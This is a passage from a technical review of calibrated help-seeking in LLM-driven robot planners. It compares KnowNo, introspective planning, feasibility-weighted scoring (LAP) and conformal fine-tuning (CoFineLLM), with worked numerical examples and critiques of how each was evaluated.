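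Reasoning without labels reduced unneeded requests, but the robot also made more mistakes. On 200 clear instructions with GPT-4 Turbo, KnowNo asked for help on 36.5% and succeeded on 95.0%. Chain-of-thought prompting cut the help rate to 16.5%, and retrieving unchecked reasoning cut it to 8.5%, but success fell to about 87% with both. Introspective planning with direct prediction asked for help on 1.0% and succeeded on 98.5%.

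Calibration makes this comparison fairer by holding every method to the same success target. When Liang and colleagues applied conformal prediction to Retrieval-Q-CoT, the robot over-asked much more often than with introspective planning across the range of targets. Most of the apparent reduction in help requests from unchecked reasoning disappeared once the robot had to meet the target.

Reasoning alone made results worse on a dataset of only safety-critical tasks. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered GPT-4 Turbo's success rate from 55% to 47% and raised the share of its prediction sets that contained an unsafe option from 31% to 54%. With introspective planning, the success rate was 93% and only 6% of prediction sets contained an unsafe option.

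None of these baselines retrieves tasks with correct answers but no rationales, so it is unclear how much the rationales add to the answers. If the examples worked equally well without rationales, the robot could avoid much of the extra processing.

### Does longer reasoning improve the scores or only make them more extreme?

Since 2024, developers have trained reasoning models that write long chains of thought before they answer, so a planner built today may reason without being prompted to. Reasoning makes right answers more common, but its effect on confidence scores depends on the kind of score.

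Letter probabilities, which KnowNo and introspective planning both use, often get worse when the model reasons first. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, asked seven models more than 15,000 four-option exam questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning increased the probability of the chosen letter for every model, and the increase was larger when the answer was wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 11 to 28 percentage points. For GPT-4o, it shrank from 13 to 11 points because more of the answers were right, but on questions where GPT-4o gave the same answer with and without reasoning, the gap grew from 7 to 9 points.

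Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, offer an explanation from tests of vision-language models. A model's reasoning has usually settled on an answer before the model states it, so the probability of the stated answer mostly reflects agreement with that reasoning. In one example, a model concluded that a length was 3 inches when the right answer was 2, and its confidence in the wrong answer rose sharply as it reasoned. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence on average, so the amount of reasoning was not the cause. The scores also became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, which matters more for the help rate than overconfidence does.

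Reasoning before scoring favours whichever action the reasoning settled on, right or wrong. This can change the prediction sets, whereas applying the same increasing function to every score would not. Suppose that in one calibration scenario the model scores a wrong action at 0.55 and the right one at 0.30. After reasoning to the wrong action, it might score them at 0.97 and 0.01. If this happens in more than 15% of calibration scenarios and the target is 85%, the threshold drops to about 0.01 or lower, and the robot asks for help on any clear task where a wrong action scores above the threshold.

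When many instructions are ambiguous, better reasoning can't prevent errors if the model always commits to one meaning. If 60% of tasks have two equally likely meanings, the model will be wrong on 30% of tasks even if its reasoning is otherwise perfect. The threshold then depends on the scores the model gives to the meanings it rejected. A useful explanation for a robot therefore keeps both meanings open, as the human-labelled rationales in introspective planning do.

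Part of the cause may lie in how reasoning models learn. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, point out that such a reward favours certainty. If an answer is right 70% of the time and the model chooses it with probability u, its expected reward is

0.7u + 0.3(1 − u) = 0.3 + 0.4u,

which is highest at u = 1. A scoring rule that penalises the squared error of the probabilities would instead be best at u = 0.7. For an instruction with two equally likely meanings, the expected reward is 0.5 whatever u is, so nothing in the reward encourages the model to report an even split. Gao and colleagues trained four small models with the squared-error rule, applied to the answer probabilities after reasoning. At an error rate of 20%, the models could answer 12 to 38 percentage points more of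 the questions than models trained on correctness alone.

Agreement between repeated answers may be a better score for reasoning models. Welch and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and found that agreement remained reliable with reasoning and often improved. But Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that wrong answers also agree more often when the model reasons. The study used two sizes of Qwen3, an open model whose reasoning can be switched on and off. On four-option science questions, the chance that two wrong answers from the smaller model matched rose from 65% to 77% with reasoning. However, reasoning reduced the share of hard questions, those on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average across five benchmarks.

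When a planner scores actions by counting repeated answers, reasoning first makes the right action score badly in fewer scenarios, but lowers its score further in those that remain. The threshold depends on how common these scenarios are. With an 85% target, reducing their share from 37% to 14% could raise the threshold a lot, while reducing it from 60% to 30% might barely change the threshold.

The reasoning text can also provide a confidence score. One popular method averages the model's confidence in each token over a sliding window and takes the lowest average. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested this method on 500 maths problems with a small reasoning model and found that the score mostly measured how long the reasoning was. After controlling for length, the score gave no information about whether the answer was right.

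### What happens to confidence stated in words?

The evidence on stated confidence is mixed. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with versions that don't reason at length. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 settings. On trivia questions, switching on reasoning in Qwen3-32B reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 21 to 6 percentage points. The chance that a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one, a measure of discrimination, also rose from 65% to 81%.

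Yoon and colleagues attribute the gain to considering alternatives and backtracking, because removing these steps made calibration significantly worse. Reasoning didn't improve discrimination everywhere. On two sets of maths questions, GLM-4 separated right from wrong answers slightly better than its reasoning counterpart.

More reasoning doesn't always help a model that already reasons. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) tested how well Gemini 2.5 Flash could judge the confidence level that experts assigned to scientific statements. On climate statements, its overconfidence grew from 6% with no reasoning to 21.3% with a 384-token reasoning budget. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked at questions that models got wrong at every reasoning level. Moving from low to high reasoning increased the calibration error by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's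 o3-mini and by 2 points for Claude. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) found a similar pattern, mainly in small models on questions designed to elicit wrong answers.

These findings can all be true, because reasoning that tests alternatives can reveal a reason for doubt, while reasoning that only argues for the first answer makes the model more confident in it. However, most of the questions had a single right answer, unlike ambiguous instructions.

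Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, studied problems with many right answers, such as finding every timetable that satisfies a set of rules. This is closer to a robot's task of finding every action that an instruction could mean. After short reasoning, models found few of the solutions but were highly confident that their lists were complete. On average, their confidence exceeded the share of solutions they found by more than 78 percentage points. Models that reasoned at length found more solutions and were less overconfident, although the gap for open models was still above 56 points.

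Adding the sentence "Wait, there may be other solutions" helped models that used short reasoning find more right answers. Combining the answers from 32 separate runs of Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, raised the share of timetables found from 10% to 50%. A planner could similarly pool the interpretations from several runs, which should catch more ambiguous instructions. But this would take more compute, and any wrong interpretation in the pool could cause an unneeded question.

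### Do reasoning models notice when they should ask?

A robot can't rely on a reasoning model to ask for clarification unprompted. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer as written. Some leave out a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight in a question about its medicine dose, and others don't make clear what the user wants. The right response is to abstain, which can mean asking for clarification or pointing out what is missing.

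Two reasoning models, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning and s1.1, which is based on Qwen 2.5 32B, abstained 24% less often on average than the models they were built from. The reasoning models often invented the missing information and then gave a definite answer. When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy improved, but it abstained no more often on one set of maths problems and less often on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

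The reasoning often included doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models can to some extent detect internally whether a problem can be solved, but their output often doesn't reflect this. In a robot, this would lead to overstepping. For example, the reasoning might mention that there are two drawers, and the robot would still put the Coke in the top one.

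This may help explain why introspective planning worked. Its examples show the model that it should answer with two letters when two options are valid, so doubt in the explanation affects the decision. Kirichenko and colleagues got a related effect by adding a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) that described when not to answer. Models with and without reasoning training then abstained more often, with no significant rise in unnecessary abstentions. The researchers still doubt that a prompt fixes the underlying weakness. Their models date from 2025 or earlier, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones.

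### Can a guarantee cover the reasoning as well?

KnowNo's guarantee covers only the final action, so a robot can succeed despite bad reasoning. *Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models* (Li, Zhao and Huai, 2026) proposes CoRAP, a method with a stricter guarantee that requires the prediction set to contain a right answer with valid reasoning.

CoRAP samples complete responses one at a time and uses three thresholds. A response enters the set if its average log probability per token is high enough. Sampling stops when the best response passes a second, similar threshold and its answer is probable enough given its reasoning. The calibration tries many combinations of thresholds, keeps those it can show meet the user's error limit, and picks the one that gives the smallest sets. If no combination qualifies, the system abstains.

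The third threshold relies on the kind of probability that Fu and colleagues and Welch and colleagues found to be inflated. The guarantee still holds, but the prediction sets may have to be larger. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) applies conformal methods to a different problem, the uncertainty that remains after a system combines answers from several lines of reasoning.

A robot that asks for help may not need CoRAP's stricter standard, which requires valid reasoning. If the person picks the Coke from a list, the model's reason for including it doesn't matter, and the stricter standard could add options to the list without preventing any mistakes. The reasoning matters more when the robot acts alone, because a model that chooses the right action for a bad reason may choose the wrong one in a different kitchen.

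## Does checking whether an action is feasible reduce requests?

Introspective planning has the model reason before it scores the options, while LAP, Mullen and Manocha's method, corrects the scores afterwards. It multiplies each candidate action's letter score by a feasibility value between 0 and 1, which removes impossible or unsafe actions from the prediction set. In tests with GPT-4 (2023), this lowered the help rate by 21 percentage points at the same success rate, both in simulation and on a real robot. But if the check rejects right actions too often, conformal calibration can make the robot ask for help more often than it would without the check.

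### Three ways to measure feasibility

If p*(y) is the letter score of action y and a(y) is its feasibility value, LAP's confidence score is

p(y) = p*(y) × a(y).

Mullen and Manocha tried three versions of a(y):

- **Object check.** The value is 1 if every object named in the action is on the list of objects in the scene, and 0 otherwise.
- **Vision check.** A vision model that can search an image for any named object gives the probability that each object is there, and the value is the average. It drops to 0 if the object is in the same place as one already on the list, which usually means that the planner has invented a second name for it.
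- **Safety check.** The language model reads the object list and the action, and answers whether the action is possible and safe. The value is the probability of "True".

Suppose a counter holds a bottled tea, an apple and a sponge, and the instruction is "Bring me my iced tea". The wording leads the model to propose an object that isn't one of these.

| Candidate action | Letter score | Object check | Product |
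|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the iced tea | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick up the bottled tea | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.07 | 1 | 0.07 |
| An option not listed here | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Pick up the sponge | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 |

At a threshold of 0.21, KnowNo would keep both teas as options and ask which one the person wants, although only the bottled tea is there. With the object check, the robot fetches the bottled tea without asking.

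The object check can't help with KnowNo's microwave example, because both bowls are on the counter. The safety check can. If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.95 for the plastic bowl and 0.03 for the metal one, their scores change from 0.44 and 0.41 to 0.42 and 0.01. Only the plastic bowl reaches the threshold of 0.21, so the robot acts. (In practice, a new calibration would also change the threshold.)

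A feasibility check cannot remove a question about a real preference. If a Coke and a Pepsi are both on the counter, picking up either is possible and safe, so the check leaves both scores unchanged.

### How much did it help?

Mullen and Manocha used KnowNo's two sets of tasks. In the simulation, a robot arm rearranges coloured blocks and bowls. In the kitchen tests, a wheeled robot without an arm drove to the chosen object and a person put it in the robot's basket. The robot succeeded if it chose the right action, stopped within a metre of the target and faced it.

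| | Simulated tabletop | Robot in a kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Best version | Object check | Object check × safety check |
| Success rate at which help rates are compared | 60% | 70% |
| Help rate, KnowNo → LAP | 30.1% → 8.9% | 63% → 42% |
| Area under the success–help curve, KnowNo → LAP | 0.699 → 0.780 | 0.67 → 0.72 |

In relative terms, the help rate fell by just over 70% in simulation and by a third on the robot. The gain looks more modest when averaged over all help rates, with LAP succeeding on about eight percentage points more tasks in simulation and five points more in the kitchen.

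In simulation, the safety check did slightly worse than the object check, and the vision check also did worse. Mullen and Manocha think the vision check made the options harder to separate. This may be partly because it averages the probabilities of the objects an action names. If an action names a real object given a probability of 0.9 and an imagined object given a probability of 0.1, its value is 0.5, whereas the object check would reject the action.

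On the kitchen tasks, the object check and the safety check each improved on KnowNo, and multiplying them worked best. The object check removed imagined objects, and the safety check helped with dangerous instructions. However, the safety check's prompt includes a worked example that marks putting a metal bowl in a microwave as "False". The kitchen tasks include similar instructions, so the result may overstate how well the check would recognise other dangers.

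The object check depends on an accurate list of objects. In most tests the list was correct by design, but in 20 further scenarios Mullen and Manocha generated it with LLaVA, a vision-language model. In four of these, LLaVA listed objects that weren't there. The object check accepts such objects because they are on the list, but the vision check helped screen them out.

LAP also did better than KnowNo with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. With GPT-4 Turbo, it reached its best performance at half KnowNo's help rate. Using the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo for only the safety check raised the help rate by less than 4% on average.

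Mullen and Manocha also tested whether fine-tuning could replace the newer model. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on simulated tasks and held out some ambiguities for testing, including one whole type. Help rates rose by 14% on average, largely because the model did worse on the ambiguities it had not seen. Fine-tuning only the scoring step lowered help rates by less than 5% on average, but the robot asked more often about the held-out ambiguities. The fine-tuned models still did worse than LAP using GPT-4 without fine-tuning. GPT-4 is a stronger model than GPT-3.5 Turbo, so this comparison doesn't show what fine-tuning could do for a model as strong as GPT-4.

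### What does a swept threshold leave out?

LAP doesn't set its threshold by conformal calibration. Mullen and Manocha tried a range of thresholds on the test tasks for both LAP and KnowNo, and the help rates above and the area under the curve both come from that sweep. This is a reasonable way to compare two kinds of score, because neither gets a better-chosen threshold. But a user has to choose a threshold before seeing the results, and the sweep doesn't guarantee that the chosen threshold will produce the desired success rate. LAP's scores could be calibrated with KnowNo's method, though the reported reduction in help requests might then change.

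The success rates in the comparison are also low. If 57% of the kitchen instructions are ambiguous, as Ivanova and colleagues' count suggests, and each has two equally likely meanings, a perfect planner could succeed on about 71% of tasks without asking for help. LAP asked for help on 42% of tasks and succeeded on 70%. The KnowNo baseline also looks weak, since Ren and colleagues reported a help rate of 67% and a success rate of 87% with PaLM-2L. Differences in the models or prompts may explain this. In simulation, for instance, Mullen and Manocha used one prompt for all ambiguities, whereas Ren and colleagues matched the worked examples to each type of ambiguity.

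Empty sets may make the reduction in help requests look larger than it is. LAP's products are never higher than the original letter scores, so at the same threshold LAP produces at least as many empty sets as KnowNo. The reported help rate doesn't count these sets. In simulation, the robot failed on 40% of tasks, and some of those failures may have been requests that the 8.9% help rate leaves out.

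Ivanova and colleagues applied conformal calibration to LAP in the AmbiK study and the rerun of KnowNo's kitchen tasks, where LAP missed its success target by more than 60 percentage points. Their calibration values for LAP suggest a fault in the setup. They range from 1.18 to 3.35, but LAP's score is one minus a product of probabilities, which can't exceed 1. In four of the five model configurations, LAP's value equals e raised to the power of KnowNo's value, within rounding (1.00 becomes 2.72, and 0.57 becomes 1.77). Ivanova and colleagues also describe LAP as multiplying *log* probabilities by feasibility. Log probabilities are zero or negative, so if the code did this, a feasibility of zero would give an imagined object the highest possible score. The rerun is therefore weak evidence against feasibility checks.

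### What does the Bayesian version change?

*LBAP* (Mullen and Manocha, 2025), a revision of the LAP paper presented at the IROS robotics conference, describes the method as Bayesian inference, which updates a probability using new evidence. The evidence covers scene grounding (what is in the scene) and world knowledge (such as what is safe). The paper reports the same headline result as LAP, a help rate more than 33% lower at 70% success, so the revision may have changed the reasoning behind the method more than its performance.

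Bayes' rule shows what the original formula lacks. It treats the letter score as the probability before the check and gives

P(y given the check) = p*(y)a(y) / sum of p*(y′)a(y′) over all options y′.

LAP's 2024 formula is only the numerator of this fraction. In the iced tea example, the products sum to 0.55, so dividing by the total would raise the bottled tea's score from 0.40 to 0.73. Like temperature scaling, this division can change the order of scores across scenarios, and therefore the threshold and the help rate.

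The division matters most when the check rejects every listed action. Suppose "an option not listed here" has a letter score of 0.05 and everything else gets zero. Without the division, the set is probably empty, so the person can only stop the robot. The division raises the score to 1, and the person can name the missing action.

### What happens when the check is wrong?

Wrongly rejecting the right action does much more harm than wrongly approving an action. If the check wrongly approves an action, the action roughly keeps its letter score and the robot does about as well as it would have without the check. If the check rejects the right action, that action scores zero or close to it.

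The object check can easily reject a correct action because it compares names. In the iced tea example, the rejected action and the accepted one probably refer to the same bottle. If the model had proposed only "Pick up the iced tea", the check would have rejected the right action. In a similar example from Mullen and Manocha, the user asks for a coffee cup and the planner proposes picking up a "coffee cup" that isn't listed under that name.

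The sweep partly hides this drawback because every threshold in it is above zero, so an action with a score of zero never enters a set. In the sweep, wrong rejections therefore limit how often the robot can succeed but don't lead to more questions. Conformal calibration has to reach the success target, so it lowers the threshold instead.

With 400 calibration scenarios and a target of 85%, the threshold is the 60th-lowest right-action score. Each wrongly rejected action takes up one of the lowest places. The rest of the scenarios then have to meet a stricter target:

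| Right actions scored zero | Threshold's position among the other right-action scores | Effective target for those scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60th of 400 | 85% |
| 20 | 40th of 380 | 89.5% |
| 40 | 20th of 360 | 94.4% |
| 56 | 4th of 344 | 98.8% |
| 60 or more | none (the threshold is zero) | 100% |

In the last row, every option returns to the prediction set, including the imagined objects and the metal bowl in the microwave, so the robot asks for help every time. With the stricter calibration that KnowNo uses to allow for an unlucky calibration set, 44 wrong rejections are enough to cause this. LAP keeps only scores strictly above the threshold, whereas conformal prediction also keeps scores equal to it. Under LAP's rule, a threshold of zero would still exclude the rejected actions, and the robot would miss its target instead.

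A check can therefore raise the help rate well before the threshold reaches zero. Whether it reduces requests overall depends on how many wrong runners-up it removes and how far it lowers the threshold. Mullen and Manocha don't report how often their checks rejected a correct action.

The safety check rarely gives exactly zero, but mistakenly giving the right action a score near zero does nearly as much damage. If the right action has a letter score of 0.80 and a feasibility of 0.01, the product is 0.008, which is lower than the product for many wrong actions. *Language as a Sensor* (2026), a study of robots that locate objects from spoken or written descriptions, found a similar problem when it combined each language model's predictions with the same visual observations. With every general-purpose model tested, the combined estimate gave the true location less probability than a uniform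 guess would have. Only a model trained to give calibrated predictions improved on the uniform guess throughout.

One possible remedy is to set a minimum feasibility value. With a minimum of 0.1, a wrongly rejected action with a letter score of 0.80 would still score 0.08, while the metal bowl would fall from 0.41 to 0.041. A threshold of 0.05 would then keep the right action and exclude the metal bowl. The minimum would need testing, because it would keep more wrong actions when the threshold is very low.

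### Checking predicted outcomes

The planner by Yuan and colleagues, which chooses among predicted outcomes, accounts for feasibility when it generates options instead of when it scores them. A world model (a network that predicts what the robot's cameras would see next) simulates ten possible movements, Gemini 3 Flash describes the results in words, and the system merges identical descriptions. An action that the robot can't perform should therefore not appear among the options.

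Gemini 2.0 Flash then scores the options in two steps. It lists what the user might mean, with a probability for each meaning θ, and then scores every option under each meaning:

P(y) = sum over θ of P(y given θ) × P(θ).

Suppose the instruction is to put a block in the hole on the user's dominant-hand side, but all ten movements put it in the right-hand hole. If the model assigns an 85% probability to the user being right-handed and 0.95 to the matching answer under each meaning, the right-hand hole scores 0.815 and "none of the above" scores 0.185. If asked directly, the model would assign nearly all its confidence to the right-hand hole, because that is the only outcome the movements produce.

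At a success target of 85%, these scores gave the best balance between coverage and questions on all three tasks that Yuan and colleagues tested. Asking the model to reason step by step and then state its probabilities often raised the share of cases with a question to nearly 100%.

In 20 ambiguous trials with a cup and two bins, the planner succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a similar system without calibration. Wrong actions fell from eight to two, and the robot rightly asked for help in five trials. In 20 clear trials, it made one unneeded request. The samples are small, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predicting outcomes because the other system lacked calibration.

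In LAP, a wrong rejection appears in the calibration data as a low score, so the robot compensates by asking more. Yuan and colleagues' calibration misses mistaken predictions because they label the right options from the predicted outcomes, which they assume match reality. If the world model predicts that a block will slide into a hole but the block jams, the robot fails without asking more questions. They report slightly lower success on tasks that require precise contact, which their world model simulates less well. Calibrating on complete tasks, as in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, would catch such errors.

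## Can a model be trained to ask less often?

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of a task, can greatly reduce help requests. In the main experiment on robot planning, a small language model needed help at every step before training and at 12.7% of steps after ordinary fine-tuning. Adding a penalty for leaving wrong actions in the prediction set reduced this to 9.7%.

Ren and colleagues tried fine-tuning in 2023 to strengthen Binary and Prompt Set, two of the methods they compared with KnowNo, but it didn't work. They used GPT-3 (davinci), the most powerful model that OpenAI then let customers fine-tune. It answered the multiple-choice questions very inaccurately, and even with thousands of training examples, every fine-tuned version overfitted, meaning that it learned those examples without getting better at new ones. Ren and colleagues hoped that later work would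 train a model to estimate its uncertainty better and then apply conformal prediction. CoFineLLM, which Wang and colleagues presented at the Learning for Dynamics and Control conference in June 2026, does this.

### What ordinary training leaves out

Ordinary training minimises cross-entropy, which for each example is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right action. This loss doesn't depend on the threshold or on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong actions. Suppose the right action scores 0.60 in two scenarios. In the first, one wrong action scores 0.30 and three others share the remaining 0.10. In the second, four wrong actions score 0.10 each. The cross-entropy is 0.51 in both, but at a threshold of 0.20 the robot asks in the first scenario and acts in the second.

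With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimizing cross-entropy would make the scores equal the true conditional probabilities, which give the smallest possible prediction sets. Real models fall short of this, and a different training objective can change where they make their errors.

Colombo and Vovk (2020), in *Training conformal predictors*, tested this idea on a very small scale. They tuned the single adjustable number in a handwritten-digit classifier to minimize the support that conformal prediction gave to wrong answers. The resulting classifier seemed to do better than one tuned in the usual way, to minimize prediction error.

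### Rehearsing calibration during training

Stutz, Dvijotham and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Optimal Conformal Classifiers*, extended the idea to neural networks with a method called conformal training, or ConfTr. A network learns from small batches of examples, and ConfTr runs a practice calibration on each batch:

1. Split the batch in half.
2. Use the first half to calculate a threshold, as in ordinary calibration.
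3. In the second half, give every answer a soft membership between 0 and 1 instead of a firm place inside or outside the set. The formula is σ((score − threshold)/T), where σ is an S-shaped curve and T controls its steepness. With T = 0.1, an answer 0.2 above the threshold gets 0.88, and one 0.2 below it gets 0.12.
4. Add up the memberships. If the total exceeds 1, adjust the network to reduce it.

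Soft membership is necessary because a network learns from small changes in its loss, and the result of a firm in-or-out rule doesn't change gradually with a score. After training, the user discards the thresholds used in training and calibrates on fresh data, so the coverage guarantee is unaffected.

With a 99% coverage target, the best version of ConfTr cut the average set size from 2.05 answers to 1.67 on pictures of clothing, but only from 10.63 to 10.44 on CIFAR-100. Stutz and colleagues trained only the last layer of an existing network for CIFAR-100, and they suspect that the features it had already learned left little room for improvement. On handwritten letters, the average set size fell from 2.66 answers to 2.49 even though the share of correct first choices also fell, from 83.8% to 77.5%.

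The practice calibration needs large batches. With 100 handwritten digits per batch, only 50 were available for setting a 99% threshold, and accuracy fell from about 90% to between 11% and 22%. *Direct Prediction Set Minimization via Bilevel Conformal Classifier Training* (2025) avoids this problem by learning the threshold alongside the model, and reports sets 20% smaller than those of the best earlier method. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Training with Provably Controllable Learning Bounds* (2025) drops soft membership and instead weights each example's cross-entropy by the rank of the right answer. Its sets were 21% smaller on average than those of earlier conformal training methods. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) combines an ordinary classification loss with a penalty on sets above a chosen size. All three papers study classifiers, so their percentages may not carry over to help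 rates.

### How CoFineLLM penalises a rival action

CoFineLLM also combines an ordinary loss with a penalty. Its batches hold only four examples, far too few to set a threshold, so Wang and colleagues recalculate the threshold every 10 rounds of training on 400 separate missions. For one example, with threshold t, the loss is

−log(right action's score) + λ × penalty.

The penalty is the amount by which the highest-scoring wrong action's score exceeds t, or zero if it doesn't. It applies only if the right action is already in the prediction set. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts.

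The table shows three cases with t = 0.20 and λ = 0.1.

| Case | Right action | Strongest wrong action | Cross-entropy | Penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right action in the set with a rival | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.511 | 0.10 | 0.521 |
| Right action alone in the set | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.288 | 0 | 0.288 |
| Right action outside the set | 0.10 | 0.70 | 2.303 | 0 | 2.303 |

In the last case the wrong action is 0.50 above the threshold, but there is no penalty because the model first needs to learn the right answer. Wang and colleagues reason that narrowing the set too early would interfere with that learning.

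The penalty targets the help rate more directly than ConfTr's size loss does. The robot asks one question whether the set contains one wrong action or three, and the penalty is no larger for three if the highest-scoring wrong action has the same score.

At λ = 0.1 the penalty has only a small effect. In the first case, cross-entropy pushes down the rival's raw output with a strength of 0.30, the rival's score. The penalty adds 0.1 × 0.30 × 0.70, or 0.021, which makes the push 7% stronger. The increase can never exceed λ, here 10%. The penalty also treats the threshold as fixed between updates, so it can lower rivals' scores but doesn't directly reward raising the right-action scores that determine the threshold, which is left to cross-entropy.

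### Results in a grid world

Wang and colleagues tested CoFineLLM in BabyAI-Text, a simulator in which a robot moves around a six-by-six grid containing keys, balls, boxes and doors. Text describes what the robot sees ("You see a yellow ball 1 step left"). At each step the model chooses among the same six actions: turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop and toggle. The simplest missions are to reach an object, and the hardest are to put one object next to another.

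Wang and colleagues trained Gemma3-1B, a small open model that Google released in 2025, on 4,000 missions, starting with the easy ones. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. For calibration, they used the lowest score the model gave the right action in each mission.

Each cell below gives the result for ordinary fine-tuning, then for CoFineLLM with λ = 0.1. Both used the same data and training schedule, and the CoFineLLM model was trained for a 95% target throughout. The figures in the first four rows come from 400 new missions.

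| Success target | Steps with a request | Missions planned unaided | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% → 1.0% | 76.3% → 92.2% | 96.1% → 97.0% |
| 90% | 7.2% → 4.4% | 60.0% → 70.3% | 97.3% → 97.6% |
| 95% | 12.7% → 9.7% | 41.2% → 49.8% | 98.7% → 98.7% |
| 96% | 14.4% → 13.3% | 37.8% → 38.3% | 98.8% → 99.0% |
| 95%, different grids and objects | 11.7% → 6.0% | 58.9% → 71.7% | 95.1% → 98.1% |

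Before any fine-tuning, the model put all six actions in every set, so the robot asked for help at every step. At the 95% target, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the request rate by 87 percentage points, and the penalty lowered it by another three.

The penalty removes nearly three quarters of help requests at a target of 85%, but only 7% at 96%. The reduction stays close to three percentage points up to a 95% target, then falls to about one. The penalty stops applying to a rival once its score drops below the training threshold, so many rivals may end up just under it. A stricter target lowers the threshold, which would return those rivals to the prediction set. If this explanation is right, a user should train for a target at least as strict as the one the robot will use.

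The drop could also be noise. With 400 calibration missions, moving from 95% to 96% shifts the threshold from about the 20th-lowest score to the 16th-lowest, and the published averages over three runs include no measure of spread. ConfTr showed no such drop on handwritten letters, where training for 99% coverage reduced the average set size by 18% at a 99.5% target and by 13% at 99.9%.

Wang and colleagues also varied λ at the 95% target. The help rate was 9.7% at λ = 0.1, 10.1% at 0.3 and 11.5% at 0.5. They call 0.3 the best trade-off, but 0.1 gave fewer requests, more unaided missions and the same average set size. They tested nothing between 0 and 0.1, so the best value may be in that range.

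### Why is coverage so far above the target?

Coverage at the 85% target was 97%. Conformal prediction should give coverage close to its target when scores don't tie. With 400 calibration missions and 400 test missions, chance would usually move the result by only two or three percentage points, so something else must be raising it.

One possibility is that many steps have more than one right action. For example, a robot that needs to face the other way can turn left twice or right twice. Calibration uses the score of one labelled action at each step, while the coverage figure counts missions with a correct plan. If a plan can be correct without matching the labels, calibration treats some correct actions as errors and sets the threshold lower than necessary.

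The excess coverage affects the help rate more than the penalty does. With ordinary fine-tuning and an 85% target, the robot asked for help at 3.7% of steps and coverage was 96.1%. With CoFineLLM and a 95% target, it asked at 9.7% of steps. A user who needed 95% success in this grid world would have received fewer requests with the lower target and no penalty. However, the formal guarantee would be only 85%, so the user would need further tests before relying on the higher coverage.

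### Does the training carry over to new settings?

The last row of the results table comes from 80 missions on smaller, three-by-five-cell grids with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. Wang and colleagues kept the threshold from the original grids, so the coverage guarantee no longer applied, but coverage stayed above 95%. CoFineLLM roughly halved the help rate. The robot planned about ten more of the 80 missions without help than with ordinary fine-tuning.

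This is better than the result for LAP's fine-tuned planner, which asked more often about kinds of ambiguity it hadn't seen in training. But although the new grids had different objects, the four types of mission were the same. The new missions may also have been easier, since the ordinary fine-tuned model planned 59% of them unaided, compared with 41% on the original grids. Wang and colleagues ran some of the plans on a real wheeled robot and arm.

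A kitchen would be a harder test than the grid world, where the six actions never change, because KnowNo's planner has to generate new options for each scene. Gemma3-1B is also very small by current standards and couldn't do the task before training, so it had a lot of room to improve. A larger model that already ranks most actions correctly might gain less. The method also requires access to a model's weights and control over its training loss, which rules out most models that companies offer only as a service.

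### Why did the earlier conformal loss fail?

Wang and colleagues trained the same model with a version of ConfTr's loss, and the robot still asked for help at every step. They attribute this to confident mistakes. Before training, Gemma gave a large score to a wrong action on every validation question, which left the loss with almost no gradient, the quantity used to update the model.

The soft membership Wang and colleagues used provides little training signal when the model is confidently wrong. Suppose one wrong action scores 0.995 and the other five actions, including the right one, score 0.001 each. When the raw output behind a score p rises slightly, p changes at a rate of p(1 − p), which is about 0.001 for the right action. Soft membership multiplies this by at most 2.5, so the gradient for the right action is no more than 0.0025. The cross-entropy gradient is 1 − p, or 0.999, which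 is about 400 times as large. CoFineLLM includes cross-entropy, so it can learn from confident mistakes.

However, Stutz and colleagues had already found that training on raw probabilities was difficult and unstable, probably because of "limited gradient flow". They used log probabilities instead. The logarithm of a probability p changes with the raw output at the same rate, 1 − p, as cross-entropy. Wang and colleagues' version used raw probabilities and started from the untrained planner, whereas Stutz and colleagues' CIFAR experiments started from networks that could already classify images. The comparison shows that a poor starting model needs a strong signal from its mistakes, but not which penalty works better after ordinary fine-tuning.

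### Could the penalty teach a robot to guess?

The grid-world missions state their goals clearly, so fewer questions are nearly always better. When household instructions are ambiguous, a penalty on rival actions might discourage questions the robot should ask.

Suppose an instruction has two equally likely meanings, the model scores them u and 1 − u, and the threshold is 0.20. While both meanings are in the set, the penalty is (1 − u) − 0.20 if the person means the first and u − 0.20 if the person means the second. The average penalty is 0.30 whatever u is, so it doesn't push the model towards either meaning.

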